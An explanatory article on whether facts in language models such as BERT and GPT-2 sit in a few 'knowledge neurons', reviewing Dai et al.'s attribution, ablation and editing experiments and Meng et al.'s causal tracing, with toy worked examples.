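# Knowledge neurons: are facts in language models stored in a few neurons or spread across many?

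## What it would mean for a fact to be located in a neuron

A knowledge neuron is a unit in a language model that appears to contribute strongly to the model's ability to state one particular fact correctly, such as that Dublin is the capital of Ireland. The name comes from *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers* (Dai, Dong and colleagues, 2021), which reported about four such units for each fact tested in BERT, a language model from Google. Researchers have disagreed ever since about whether those units hold the fact, give access to it, or only make the model more or less likely to give the right answer.

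A language model is a neural network that predicts missing or upcoming words in a text. It learns facts during training, which adjusts its weights, the numbers that determine how the network computes, to improve its predictions on a large body of text. After training, it can finish "The capital of Ireland is" with the right word, so the information must be somewhere in the weights, but it may not be in one particular place. If it is, someone could correct an outdated fact or delete a private one by changing a handful of numbers, but if it is spread out, an edit of that kind will probably miss part of the fact or damage something else.

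### From a prompt to an answer

To test whether a model knows a fact, researchers write the fact as a triple of subject, relation and object, such as (Ireland, capital, Dublin). Leaving out the object gives a fill-in-the-blank prompt, "The capital of Ireland is ___", and researchers usually measure the probability the model assigns to "Dublin". BERT can fill a blank anywhere in a sentence, but GPT and Llama models only continue a text to the right, so the blank has to come last. Dai and colleagues follow the convention that a model knows a fact if it predicts the correct answer. This is a thin sense of "know", but it lets researchers count the facts a model knows. The same triple can also be worded as many different prompts, such as "Ireland's capital city is ___", and a model may get one wording right and another wrong.

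BERT and nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives each token position a vector, which is a list of numbers (768 in BERT-base, the version Dai and colleagues used). This vector, called the residual stream, passes through a stack of layers (12 in BERT-base), and each layer changes it in two steps. First, attention moves information between positions, so the vector at the blank can receive information from the position of "Ireland". Then an MLP, a small two-layer network that some papers call a feed-forward network, processes each position separately. Each step adds its result to the vector instead of replacing it. After the last layer, the model scores how well each word in its vocabulary fits the vector at the blank and converts the scores to probabilities.

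The neurons in this dispute are the hidden units of the MLPs. BERT-base has 3,072 in each layer, which makes 36,864 in all. Each neuron consists of two vectors: a detecting vector k, which picks out a pattern in the input, and a writing vector v, which goes into the output. With small constant terms left out, the whole MLP is a weighted sum:

MLP(x) = f(x·k₁) v₁ + f(x·k₂) v₂ + … + f(x·kₙ) vₙ

Here x is the incoming vector, and x·k is the dot product, the sum of the products of matching entries. It is large when x contains a lot of what k picks out. The function f trims this number to give the neuron's activation. A common choice for f, ReLU, turns negative numbers into zero and leaves positive ones alone. The neuron multiplies its writing vector by the activation and adds the result to the stream. Newer models such as Llama and Gemma compute the activation as the product of two matches, but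 *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (Ye, Suzuki and colleagues, 2025) writes that version as the same kind of weighted sum.

In a toy model, the stream vector has only four numbers. The first is +1 if the text is about Ireland and −1 if it is about France. The second is 1 if the answer should be a capital. The third and fourth are the scores for the answers "Dublin" and "Paris". The vector at the blank in "The capital of Ireland is ___" is x = (1, 1, 0, 0) after the attention step. The MLP has three neurons and uses ReLU.

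| Neuron | Detecting vector | Activation | Writing vector | Adds to the stream |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 1, 0, 0) | 2 | (0, 0, 1, 0) | (0, 0, 2, 0) |
| B | (0, 1, 0, 0) | 1 | (0, 0, 1, 1) | (0, 0, 1, 1) |
| C | (−1, 1, 0, 0) | 0 | (0, 0, 0, 1) | (0, 0, 0, 0) |

The last column sums to (0, 0, 3, 1), so the stream becomes (1, 1, 3, 1), which gives Dublin a score of 3 and Paris a score of 1. Suppose the vocabulary has ten other words, each with a score of 0. The standard way to convert scores to probabilities is to raise e to the power of each score and divide by the total, which gives Dublin 61 per cent and Paris 8 per cent.

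In this network, it is easy to see that the fact is in neuron A. Its detecting vector responds to "Ireland" and "capital", and its writing vector makes "Dublin" a more likely output. Neuron B helps with capitals in general and contains nothing specific to Ireland. Neurons in real language models aren't labeled with their roles, so it is harder to see where a fact is.

### The MLP as a memory

Seen this way, an MLP resembles a lookup table, with the detecting vectors as keys and the writing vectors as values. *The Dual Form of Neural Networks Revisited* (2022) credits this observation to the transformer's inventors, in 2017. The resemblance follows from the form of the equation and holds for any two-layer network of this shape, even one with random weights, so it doesn't show what the keys and values of a trained model contain.

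In *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020) examined what activates individual neurons. (Most later work dates the paper to 2021, when it appeared at the EMNLP conference.) They used a 16-layer model that other researchers had trained on a collection of Wikipedia text with over 100 million tokens. The model has 4,096 neurons per layer, 65,536 in total, and they sampled ten from each layer. For each of these 160 neurons, they took every sentence in the training set, cut it off after every word, and collected the 25 sentence beginnings that activated the neuron most. A graduate student in language processing then wrote down any pattern that at least three of the 25 shared and marked it as shallow, such as a repeated word, or semantic, such as a common topic.

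The students found at least one pattern for every neuron and 3.6 on average, and these patterns covered 65 to 80 per cent of the sentence beginnings. One neuron in the first layer responded to text that ended with "substitutes". One in layer 13 responded to text ending in a time range, and one in layer 16 responded to text about television shows. Shallow patterns dominated in layers 1 to 9, while semantic patterns dominated in layers 10 to 16. A further test on 1,600 neurons fits this division, since deleting the last word of a text changed the activation less in the upper layers.

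The values were a weaker story. Geva and colleagues converted each writing vector into a ranking of vocabulary words, and asked whether its top word was also the word that actually came next in the text that activated the neuron most. In layers 1 to 10 that almost never happened. From layer 11 the rate climbed to 3.5 per cent. This is thousands of times better than a random guess, which would succeed 0.0004 per cent of the time, but it still means that for more than 96 neurons in 100 the key and the value don't line up on this test. (The test is strict. It compares one top word with one next word, and it assumes that the vectors in every layer are in the same "language" as the final output, which the authors themselves call naïve.)

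Geva and colleagues also measured how many neurons take part in a single prediction. A typical text activated between 10 and 50 per cent of the neurons in a layer, or roughly 400 to 2,000. In at least 68 per cent of cases, the layer's top word was not the top word of any single neuron in it. When at least one neuron's top word did match the layer's, it was a common word like "the" or "of" 60 per cent of the time. The researchers suggest that individual neurons may store a few very frequent continuations, and that the model produces the rest by combining the outputs of many neurons.

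The study didn't test facts. It used no triples, and the experimenters didn't switch off neurons to see what the model would lose. A neuron that responds to text ending in "press" reflects something about English and perhaps about newspapers, but nobody could write that as a subject, relation and object. The method also covers only the 25 training texts that activate each neuron most strongly. Ye and colleagues did a similar exercise on a newer model, Gemma-2-2B, and a reader found no clear pattern in 36 of 50 neurons from a middle layer. The two counts aren't strictly comparable, because Ye and colleagues showed ten texts per neuron instead of 25. Both studies also relied on one reader per neuron. Still, the finding that every neuron has a recognisable pattern seems specific to one model and one lenient rule.

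Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *What Does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to Do with Knowledge?*, trace how the earlier idea of MLPs as memories for patterns grew into the knowledge-neuron thesis, the claim that a model stores facts in its MLP weights and that researchers can locate each fact in a small set of units there. They reject this thesis, arguing that the MLPs hold "token expression patterns", regularities about which words go together, and that these don't amount to knowledge.

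### Four claims in one sentence

"The fact is in these neurons" can mean at least four things, and an experiment that supports one of them may provide no evidence about the others.

Locating a fact in certain neurons can mean that they influence the answer, so changing them changes it. The test is ablation, which sets a neuron's activation to zero or some other fixed value, or amplification, which increases it. In the toy network, ablating neuron A lowers the probability of Dublin from 61 per cent to 18. Ablating neuron B instead lowers it to 40, which is a big effect for a neuron with nothing about Ireland in it.

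It can mean selectivity, where changing the neurons affects this fact but not others. To test this, the experimenter keeps the neuron at zero and asks the model about something else. Ablating A has no effect on the France prompt, since A was already inactive there. Ablating B lowers the score for Paris by exactly as much as it lowered the score for Dublin. Testing selectivity requires a decent set of other questions, because a neuron that looks selective when tested on ten may not when tested on a thousand.

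It can mean that activating the neurons is sufficient to bring out the fact. The standard tool for testing this is activation patching, which copies activations from one run of the model into another. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) distinguishes two directions of copying. Copying from a spoiled prompt into a good one shows which activations are necessary for the answer. Copying from a good prompt into a spoiled one shows which activations are sufficient to restore it. If the country name is removed from the toy prompt, the first number in the stream becomes 0, and Dublin and Paris tie at 30 per cent. Restoring neuron A to its original activation of 2 raises Dublin to 54 per cent.

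Patching is also more selective than plain ablation. Zeroing a neuron removes everything it contributes, whether that concerns the landmark, the language of the sentence or the kind of answer. Copying its activation from "The Louvre is in" to "The Colosseum is in" changes the landmark and keeps the rest the same.

The strongest meaning is storage, where the information is in the units' own weights, so removing the units removes the fact however the question is asked. To test this, an experimenter removes the units and then tries paraphrases, synonyms, other languages, the reversed question, and questions that need the fact as an intermediate step. More such tests can always be added. Even neuron A, which serves only this fact, does nothing for "Dublin is the capital of ___", because its detecting vector does not respond to Dublin and its writing vector has no component for Ireland. Either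 the fact is also stored elsewhere for the reversed question, or A stores only one direction of it. Niu and colleagues require this symmetry when they judge edits. If someone changes a model so that it gives Rome as Canada's capital, it should also give Canada as the country whose capital is Rome.

A neuron can influence whether a model states a fact without storing that fact. In *Gadgets and understanding the brain*, a 2006 interview, the psychologist Richard Gregory gives the example of a radio that may howl when a part is removed. This doesn't make the part a howl suppressor, because removing it leaves a different machine, in which every other part works under new conditions. Gregory was warning neurologists against inferring a brain region's function from the symptoms that follow its loss. Similarly, cutting the wire to the radio's loudspeaker stops the news, even though the wire doesn't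 store it.

We can extend Gregory's radio example by adding a preset button for each station. Breaking one button silences only that station, so the button has influence and selectivity. Pressing it brings the station in, so it is also sufficient, as long as the rest of the radio works. But the programme still comes from a studio across town. A neuron could likewise be a switch for information stored in other weights.

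Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate this gap with a made-up circuit in which a model completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head in the first layer carries "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer responds to the combination. Restoring that neuron alone restores the answer, even though the head was also necessary, because the restored activation already includes the head's contribution. In the extreme case, copying the entire final vector at the blank restores every answer, but nobody would call that vector a store of facts.

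Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) argue in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* that if ablating some components changes a model's behaviour, the experiment supports a claim about the effect of that ablation on the prompts tested. It doesn't show that those components are the only place the behaviour comes from. This matters most when trying to delete a fact, because other components may also store it.

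### Distributed and redundant facts

If an experimenter ablates every neuron in a model one at a time and the answer never changes much, this could happen in two quite different ways.

The fact may be distributed, with many units each holding a part. Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart (1986), in *Distributed Representations*, contrasted schemes like this with a local representation, which uses one computing element for each entity, and remarked that the local scheme is so natural that many people assume it is best. To make the toy fact distributed, suppose we replace neuron A with twenty neurons that each contribute a twentieth of its effect. Ablating one of them takes Dublin from 61 per cent to 59, ablating ten takes it to 37, and ablating all twenty takes it to 18. No single part needs to represent Dublin. One neuron might promote cities and another Irish words, so that "Dublin" comes out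 on top only when their effects are added, which is the kind of composition that Geva and colleagues saw in most predictions. Each part may also belong to many other facts, as happens under superposition, where a layer represents more features than it has neurons.

Or the fact may be redundant, with more than one set of units able to produce it. Suppose we restore neuron A and add a neuron D in the next layer, with detecting vector (1, 1, −1, 0) and writing vector (0, 0, 2, 0). The −1 means that D responds to an Irish capital question only while Dublin's score is still low. Normally the stream reaching D is (1, 1, 3, 1), so the match is −1 and D adds nothing. If we ablate A, the stream reaching D is (1, 1, 1, 1), so the match is 1 and D adds 2 to Dublin's score, which leaves Dublin at 61 per cent, exactly as before. Ablating D alone also changes nothing, so by the ablation test neither neuron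 has any influence. Yet ablating both lowers Dublin to 18 per cent.

Backups of this kind exist in real models. In GPT-2, some attention heads (the parallel units that make up an attention step) complete sentences like "John and Mary went to the store. John gave a bottle of milk to" by copying the right name. When researchers ablate such a head, another that was doing little takes over, though usually only partially. Heimersheim and Nanda cite an estimate that backups compensate for about 70% of the lost effect, so an ablation would show only around 30% of the original component's effect.

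Removing units in groups helps to distinguish the two cases. Recall of a distributed fact tends to weaken as the group grows, while recall of a redundant fact persists until no sufficient set is left. The exception is a distributed fact whose parts are all indispensable, since removing any one of them breaks the answer and so reveals that part. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend the sufficiency test for redundancy, because restoring any one of the alternatives brings the answer back. But this works only if the alternatives are active in an ordinary run. Neuron D is not, so copying its ordinary activation copies a zero, and an experimenter will notice D only after removing A.

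Nobody can test every combination of tens of thousands of neurons, and the scores from testing them one at a time can mislead. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidvanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) shows that the effect activation patching assigns to a component also includes interactions, meaning the extent to which that effect depends on the state of other components. In the GPT-2 circuit for the John-and-Mary sentences, components whose importance depended on others either looked irrelevant or received inflated scores. A neuron with a score near zero may therefore still be able to produce the fact, and a neuron with a high score may owe part of it to other neurons.

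## The 2021 experiment that named knowledge neurons

Dai and colleagues, from Peking University and Microsoft Research, adopted Geva and colleagues' idea that the MLP acts as a memory and searched BERT-base for the neurons that help it state particular facts. They assumed that attention only moves information between positions, so they scored only MLP neurons, and only at the position of the blank.

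Dai and colleagues put the first version of the study online in April 2021 and presented the second at ACL, a computational linguistics conference, in May 2022. For the second version, they reran the experiment with more facts, different settings and a new comparison. The figures below come from the 2022 version unless marked otherwise.

### Scoring a neuron

The score is meant to capture how much the probability of the correct answer rises as a neuron goes from silent to its normal activation. Write w̄ for the neuron's normal activation on a prompt, and P(a) for the probability of the correct answer when an experimenter holds the neuron at activation a and lets the rest of the model run. The attribution score is

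Attr = w̄ ∫₀¹ P′(αw̄) dα

P′ is the slope of P, or how fast the probability changes as the activation changes. As α runs from 0 to 1, the activation αw̄ runs from zero to normal, and the integral is the average slope along the way. Multiplying the average slope by the distance w̄ gives the total change. This is an application of integrated gradients, a method that Sundararajan, Taly and Yan introduced in 2017. A computer can't evaluate the slope at every value of α, so Dai and colleagues used 20 equally spaced points:

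Attr ≈ (w̄/20) × [P′(w̄/20) + P′(2w̄/20) + … + P′(w̄)]

Taking the slope only at the normal activation and multiplying it by that activation would require less computation, but this gives the wrong answer when an effect has levelled off. A code notebook by Christopher Potts illustrates the problem with a function from the 2017 paper, 1 − ReLU(1 − x), which rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1 and then stays at 1. At x = 2 the slope is zero, so the simpler method attributes no effect to x, even though the output would be 0 if x were 0. Integrated gradients averages the slope along the path from x = 0 to x = 2. The slope is 1 over the first half and 0 over the second, so the average is 0.5, and multiplying by 2 gives the full effect of 1.

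For a single neuron, though, there is an easier way to get the same number. Adding up the slope over every small step from 0 to w̄ gives the difference between the two ends. Substituting a = αw̄ in the formula gives

Attr = ∫₀^w̄ P′(a) da = P(w̄) − P(0)

P(w̄) is the probability in a normal run and P(0) is the probability with the neuron set to zero, so the score as printed is the probability lost by ablating the neuron. In the toy network from the previous section, ablating neuron A lowers the probability of Dublin from 61 per cent to 18 per cent, so A scores 0.436. The 20-step sum gives 0.441, so the approximation is close here. Neuron B, the one for capitals in general, scores 0.21.

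Real experiments would probably not produce exactly these numbers, because Dai and colleagues almost certainly scaled a whole layer of neurons at once, although their printed formula varies one neuron and leaves the others alone. They report an average of 13.3 seconds to find the neurons for a fact with nine prompts. Treating BERT-base's 36,864 neurons one at a time would take 36,864 × 20 × 9, or about 6.6 million slope calculations. That is half a million per second, far more than the graphics card they used could do. Scaling a whole layer at once would give the slopes for all 3,072 of its neurons in one calculation, so the 12 layers would need only 12 × 20 × 9 = 2,160 calculations, which is easily done in 13 seconds.

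When all the neurons in a layer go from zero to normal together, their scores add up to the probability lost by ablating the whole layer. An individual score no longer equals the loss from ablating that neuron, because it depends partly on how the model behaves while the neighbouring neurons are turned down. In the toy network, A's score falls to 0.37 and B's to 0.16. Their sum, 0.53, matches the drop from 61 per cent to 8 when the whole MLP is off.

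The difference is larger when two neurons in a layer can replace each other. Suppose the output is 1 − ReLU(1 − x − y), where x and y are the two neurons' activations and both are 1. Ablating either neuron leaves the output at 1, so the printed formula gives both a score of zero. Scaling both together from 0 raises the output to 1 by the halfway point and gives each neuron a score of 0.5. Whole-layer scaling can therefore detect some redundancy within a layer that ablating single neurons misses. It would still miss a backup in a later layer that is inactive in a normal run.

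### From scores to a few neurons

For each prompt, Dai and colleagues kept the neurons that scored above 20% of that prompt's highest score. Some of these would reflect the wording more than the fact, since a neuron might respond to "is produced by" whatever the product is. To remove such neurons, they compared different wordings of the same fact and kept only the neurons that passed the cut-off for a large enough share of the wordings.

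The wordings came from ParaRel, a dataset in which experts wrote several templates for each of 38 relations. For the relation between a product and its manufacturer, the templates include "[X] is produced by [Y]", "[X] is a product of [Y]" and "[Y] and its product [X]". The researchers dropped relations with fewer than four templates, which left 27,738 facts across 34 relations, averaging 8.63 templates per relation.

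The filter removes neurons tied to one wording, but it can keep neurons that respond to only part of the fact. Every wording of (Ireland, capital, Dublin) mentions Ireland, is about a capital, and has "Dublin" as the answer, so a neuron that responds to any one of these can pass. In the toy network, B's score is nearly half of A's, well above the cut-off of 0.2, and B is active whenever the answer should be a capital, so it passes as a knowledge neuron for Ireland.

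The problem is visible in the worked example from an open-source replication, *knowledge neurons*. Its wordings for the fact that Paris is the capital of France include "The eiffel tower is situated in [blank]". This sentence shares only a connection to Paris with the others, so the neurons the method keeps may just promote the word "Paris". The replication's planned improvements include the missing control, which is to give the method a different fact in the same wording and discard the neurons that respond to both.

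Dai and colleagues found an average of 4.13 neurons per fact, mostly in the top layers. Two facts with the same relation shared 1.23 neurons on average, and two facts with different relations shared 0.09. Nearly a third of a typical fact's neurons therefore also appear in the list for another fact with the same relation, as one would expect if the method picks up neurons like B.

The average overlap of 0.09 neurons is small but well above chance. Two random sets of four neurons from 36,864 would share about 0.0005 on average, or 0.002 if all of them came from the top three layers. Knowledge neurons for unrelated facts therefore overlap about 50 to 200 times more than random ones. In an example from the first version, neuron 1122 in layer 10 appears both for the capital of Azerbaijan, Baku, and for the birthplace of the composer Kurt Schwertsik, Vienna. Both answers are capital cities, although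 only one of the questions asks for a capital.

### Switching the neurons off and turning them up

The main test was to set the activations of a fact's knowledge neurons to zero or double them, then measure the probability of the correct answer again. The two versions of the study compare as follows.

| | First version, 2021 | Published version, 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Facts | 50 for each of 34 relations | 27,738 across 34 relations |
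| Cut-off, relative to the highest score | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Share of wordings required | More than 50% | Adjusted for each relation |
| Neurons per fact | 5.99 | 4.13 |
| Change in correct probability, neurons at zero | −37.03% | −29.03% |
| Change in correct probability, neurons doubled | +46.42% | +31.17% |
| Comparison | The same neurons, tested on an unrelated fact: −0.39% and −0.15% | Neurons chosen by activation, tested on the same fact: about 1% |

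These changes are relative to the starting probability. If BERT gave the right answer a probability of 50 per cent, a fall of 29.03 per cent would bring it to 35.5 per cent, and a rise of 31.17 per cent would bring it to 65.6 per cent. An answer at 35.5 per cent may still be the model's first choice. If the right answer started at 1 per cent, the same fall would bring it to 0.71 per cent, and BERT would be wrong before and after. We therefore can't tell from the average fall how often BERT stopped giving the right answer.

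Many of the facts were probably of this second kind. In the first version, BERT named the right birthplace only 2.62 per cent of the time and the right occupation 1.09 per cent. The method still finds knowledge neurons for these facts because it uses the probability of the correct answer, however low, and because it sets the cut-off relative to the highest score, so at least one neuron always passes. The researchers count a model as knowing a fact if it predicts the correct answer, so by their definition the method can find knowledge neurons for facts the model doesn't know.

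The comparison with neurons chosen by activation shows that high activation is a poor guide to a neuron's effect on the answer, but it is a weak comparison for anything else. Attribution picks neurons because turning them down lowers the probability of the correct answer, so setting them to zero should lower it too. The size of the effect is more informative. Setting about one neuron in 9,000 to zero lowers the probability by over a quarter on average, and the same few neurons matter across several wordings, which is good evidence that they influence the answer.

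In a 2021 LessWrong discussion of the paper's first version, a commenter named Paul argued that if a neuron was chosen because the answer is sensitive to it, doubling its activation should help whether or not it retrieves a fact. He thought the result slightly undercut the idea of retrieval, because it is less obvious why a model that looks up a stored fact would do so much better when the retrieved vector is twice as long. He also doubted that the attribution method mattered much, and suspected that searching directly for neurons whose removal hurts the answer would work at least as well. The printed score is equal to single-neuron ablation, which supports him on this.

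His other objection was that suppressing the neurons left most of the original probability intact, 63 per cent in the first version and 71 per cent in the second. If the neurons held the fact, the model should have been left with little more than a guess. The remaining probability must come from somewhere else, perhaps from many neurons with small scores or from attention. The original poster replied that finding the first 40 per cent or so of where a fact is stored would still be progress, but conceded that the experiment might not have done even that.

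The first version's test on an unrelated fact is the closest the study comes to testing selectivity. The neurons mattered about 95 times more for their own fact, which seems a good result, but Paul was not convinced that the 0.39 per cent loss on the unrelated fact was small. It came from about six of the 36,864 MLP neurons. If such losses compounded, switching off a tenth of them would leave the correct answer with only about 9 per cent of its original probability. Paul's own estimate was even lower, at 2 per cent. He expected a model trained with dropout, which randomly switches off units during training, to lose less than that. If he is right, the knowledge neurons do more for unrelated facts than ordinary neurons do.

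An unrelated fact is also an easy test to pass, because zeroing a neuron for capitals would have no effect on the model's answer about who manufactures a car. A harder test would be to zero the neurons for Azerbaijan's capital and check the model's answer for France's. Some damage seems likely, since such facts share an average of 1.23 neurons. *knowledge neurons* repeated the original test on the version of BERT-base that ignores letter case, using the first version's settings. The effects were similar, except that the other facts suffered somewhat more. Its documentation suggests this may be because the supposedly unrelated facts could share a relation with the tested fact, or even be the same fact under another label.

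### Activation on ordinary web text

ParaRel's templates are short and regular, so the neurons could have been responding to something peculiar to them. Dai and colleagues therefore used the Bing search engine to collect ordinary sentences for each fact. Ten contained both the subject and the object, and the researchers blanked out the object. Ten contained only the subject, and they blanked out a random word. They also drew ten sentences at random from the whole collection. In the first version, the fact's neurons had an average activation of 0.451 on sentences of the first kind, 0.020 on those with only the subject, and −0.018 on the random ones. (BERT's activation function lets slightly negative values through, unlike ReLU.)

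So the neurons also activate outside the templates, and the subject's name alone isn't enough to activate them. But the missing word also differs between the groups. In the first group it is always the object, such as "Baku", while in the second it could be a verb or a preposition. A neuron that is active whenever a city is missing would produce the same three averages.

The individual sentences are more informative because the missing word, "Baku", stays the same. The neurons for Azerbaijan's capital had an average activation of 9.40 on a sentence saying that Baku is the capital and largest city of Azerbaijan, and 0.54 on "Time for sunrise in Baku – Azerbaijan", so they respond to more than a missing "Baku". Paul found this unsurprising, since the researchers had selected neurons on prompts that combined Azerbaijan, Baku and "capital", and the second sentence lacks one of the three. The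 sentences also don't rule out a neuron for capitals in general. Testing that would require running the same neurons on a sentence about another country's capital.

### Rewriting a fact

If a neuron's writing vector holds the answer, replacing the answer there should change what the model says. Dai and colleagues took BERT's vectors for the old answer, t, and the new one, t′, and changed the writing vector v of each selected knowledge neuron:

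v ← v − λ₁t + λ₂t′

In the first version, both multipliers were 1. In the published version, λ₁ was 1 and λ₂ was 8, so the edit added much more of the new answer than it removed of the old one.

The first version gave only three examples. The edits changed BERT's answer for Steve Jobs's employer from Microsoft to Apple, for Haiti's official language from English to French, and for the language that CherryPy, a programming library, was written in from English to Python. They modified four, five and seven neurons. Paul objected that three hand-picked cases are little evidence of how reliable the method is, and that all three replaced a wrong answer with a right one, to which BERT had likely already assigned a fair amount of probability.

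In the published version, the researchers tried to change each fact's answer to another of the same type, chosen at random. The new answer became BERT's first choice in 34.4 per cent of cases. The same edit to an equal number of random neurons never succeeded. Niu and colleagues later found that editing such neurons shifts the probabilities but often leaves the model's answer unchanged.

Even a successful edit is poor evidence that the old fact was stored in the edited neurons. In the toy network, the edit with both multipliers at 1 changes neuron A's writing vector from "Dublin" to "Paris", and the model then outputs Paris as Ireland's capital with 61 per cent probability. The same edit to neuron B with a multiplier of 8 would also make Paris the answer for Ireland, and for every other country, although B never contained anything about Ireland. Paul made the general point that adding the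 new answer's vector to the output of any active neuron should make that answer more likely, "if only in a super crude way".

The comparison with random neurons doesn't settle this, because an edit to a neuron's writing vector affects the output in proportion to the neuron's activation. A random neuron may have an activation close to zero on the prompt, so editing it would change little. A better comparison would use neurons that are just as active at the blank but have low attribution scores. If editing those also worked a third of the time, the edit would be adding a word to the output rather than replacing anything stored.

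### Erasing a relation

The researchers also tried to remove whole categories of information, with privacy in mind. They chose four relations that would be private for ordinary people: place of birth, citizenship, occupation and place of work. In the first version, they collected the knowledge neurons for all the facts in a relation and kept those that belonged to at least five facts. They replaced these neurons' writing vectors with the vector for BERT's unknown-word marker, then measured how often BERT filled the blank correctly and its perplexity on other relations. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts the right words, so lower is better.

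| Relation | Neurons changed | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Perplexity on other relations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Place of birth | 6 | 2.62% | 1.08% | 123.1 → 131.6 |
| Citizenship | 18 | 43.33% | 26.44% | 142.0 → 144.7 |
| Occupation | 9 | 1.09% | 0.55% | 121.9 → 126.5 |
| Place of work | 27 | 32.40% | 12.80% | 135.7 → 154.2 |

BERT had almost no correct answers to lose on birthplace and occupation. The other two relations are a better test, and BERT lost 39 and 60 per cent of its correct answers on them after changes to at most 27 neurons. For place of work, which had the larger loss, perplexity on other relations also rose by nearly 14 per cent. Paul worried that inserting the unknown-word vector might simply disrupt the model. The published version instead sets the writing vectors of 20 neurons per relation to zero, and measures perplexity throughout. Perplexity rose by 37 to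 141 per cent on the erased relation and by 1 to 10 per cent on the others.

These neurons clearly matter more for one kind of question than for others. But the first version selected them for belonging to several facts at once, so they are a poor place to look for any one person's birthplace. If BERT has a neuron that promotes city names in prompts about where someone works, disabling it would cause many wrong answers without erasing any individual fact. The remaining accuracy is also a problem for privacy, because BERT still gave the right place of work in about one case in eight after the edit.

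### What the number four depends on

The study's best-known result, about four neurons per fact, partly reflects the choice of settings. For each relation, Dai and colleagues adjusted the share of wordings in which a neuron had to appear until the average number of neurons fell between 2 and 5, so the overall average of 4.13 lies within a range they had set in advance. With the fixed settings in the paper's first version, the average was 5.99.

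But the settings don't entirely determine the count. If twenty neurons contributed equally to a fact in every wording, all twenty would pass the cut-off and the filter, and no adjustment would bring the count down to five. The researchers could reach their target, which suggests that few neurons score highly across many wordings. The count leaves out neurons with low scores, however. Suppose the highest-scoring neuron for a fact scores 0.05, which puts the cut-off at 0.01. A hundred neurons scoring 0.005 each would all be discarded, although their combined score is ten times that of the top neuron. Since 71 per cent of the probability survives ablation, many low-scoring neurons could be contributing to the fact.

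There also aren't enough neurons for each fact to have its own. At 4.13 neurons per fact, 27,738 facts would need about 114,600 separate neurons, so the average neuron would have to serve about three facts, or more than nine if the facts were all stored in the top four layers. The dataset covers only 34 relations, and a model trained on Wikipedia and thousands of books has presumably learned many others.

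A fact could still be identified by its neurons, since 36,864 neurons can form about 77 million billion different groups of four. Each fact could have its own group even if every neuron belonged to many groups. But then only the combination would be specific to the fact, and the fact would be distributed, if only over a few neurons. Deleting a single fact would be difficult, because zeroing any of its neurons would also weaken the other facts that depend on that neuron.

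Dai and colleagues list some limits. They used only fill-in-the-blank prompts, while ordinary text often expresses facts less directly, and they left open whether a model can use stored facts for reasoning. They also used only single-token answers, which excluded names that BERT splits into several tokens. *knowledge neurons* extends the method to GPT-style models by averaging the scores across the tokens of a longer answer, but this assumes that the same neurons are responsible for the beginning and the end of a name.

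The choice to score only neurons at the blank may matter more than any of these. Few steps separate the top layers at that position from the predicted word, so neurons there can have a large effect on the answer even if, as later critics have argued, they only steer the output. A neuron at the position of "Azerbaijan" might supply the information they respond to, which attention then carries to the blank, but the method would never have scored it.

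## Locating and editing facts by layer

While Dai and colleagues looked for facts in individual neurons, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) studied which layers of a model matter for a fact, and at which word of the prompt. In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, they traced facts to the MLPs in the middle layers, then rewrote facts by changing the weights of a single MLP. Their work is the other main support for the knowledge-neuron thesis, though it is better evidence that MLPs store facts than that a few neurons do. A 2023 study also cast doubt on whether we can learn anything from the rewriting about where the facts were.

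### Causal tracing

Meng and colleagues worked mainly with GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers and 1.5 billion weights. Their method, causal tracing, runs the model three times on a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown ___".

In the first run, the model processes the prompt normally and answers "Seattle", and the experimenters save every vector it computes. In the second run, they add random noise to the vectors for "Space Needle" before the first layer, so these vectors no longer identify the subject, and the probability of "Seattle" falls. In the third run, they keep the noise but restore one saved vector, at one token and one layer, and let the model compute the rest. This step is activation patching, and it tests whether the restored vector is sufficient to recover the answer. The vector's score, called its indirect effect, is the probability of "Seattle" in the third run minus its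 probability in the second.

The noise can reduce an answer's probability almost to zero. On a similar Space Needle prompt in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023), it cut the probability that GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights, assigned to "Seattle" from 92.3 per cent to 0.1 per cent.

For 1,000 facts that GPT-2 XL gets right, noise lowered the average probability of the correct answer from 27.0 per cent to 8.5 per cent. The table below shows how much of the lost probability was recovered.

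| What the experimenters restored | Where | Average gain, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| One whole residual-stream vector | Last token of the subject, layer 15 | 8.7 |
| MLP outputs from ten layers in a row | Last token of the subject, around layer 17 | 6.6 |
| Attention outputs from ten layers in a row | Last token of the subject | 1.6 |
| Attention outputs from ten layers in a row | Last word of the prompt, around layer 32 | 8.0 |

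As expected, late layers matter at the last word of the prompt, because the model's answer is computed from that position. The new finding was the early site, at the last token of the subject. GPT models process text from left to right, so this is the first position where the available context includes the whole name. At that site, the MLPs have about four times the effect of attention.

The MLP figure comes from restoring ten layers at once, because restoring the output of a single MLP generally had a negligible effect. Meng and colleagues took this to mean that the information builds up over several layers. Ten layers of GPT-2 XL contain 64,000 MLP neurons, so even the best evidence from tracing involves far more neurons than the four that Dai and colleagues identified.

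Late attention also has a slightly larger effect than the middle MLPs. Meng and colleagues propose that the MLPs recall properties of the subject and that attention later copies the result to the end of the prompt. The scores in the table can't establish this division, because a restored vector includes everything that earlier layers contributed.

They therefore ran a further test, again restoring a clean vector at the last subject token but freezing the MLPs there at their outputs from the noisy run. Restoring a vector from the lowest layers now had little effect, while restoring one from a higher layer worked about as well as before. A clean early vector seems to help only if the middle MLPs can process it. Freezing attention in the same way did not produce this pattern.

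*Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) criticises this test for not suppressing the influence of attention enough. Its own test instead blocked the output of each module directly. In models based on Alibaba's Qwen, early attention contributed more than the MLPs at the last subject token. Meng and colleagues had already noticed a stronger role for early attention in GPT-J and in GPT-NeoX, which has 20 billion weights, and suggested that attention might store more of the facts in those models.

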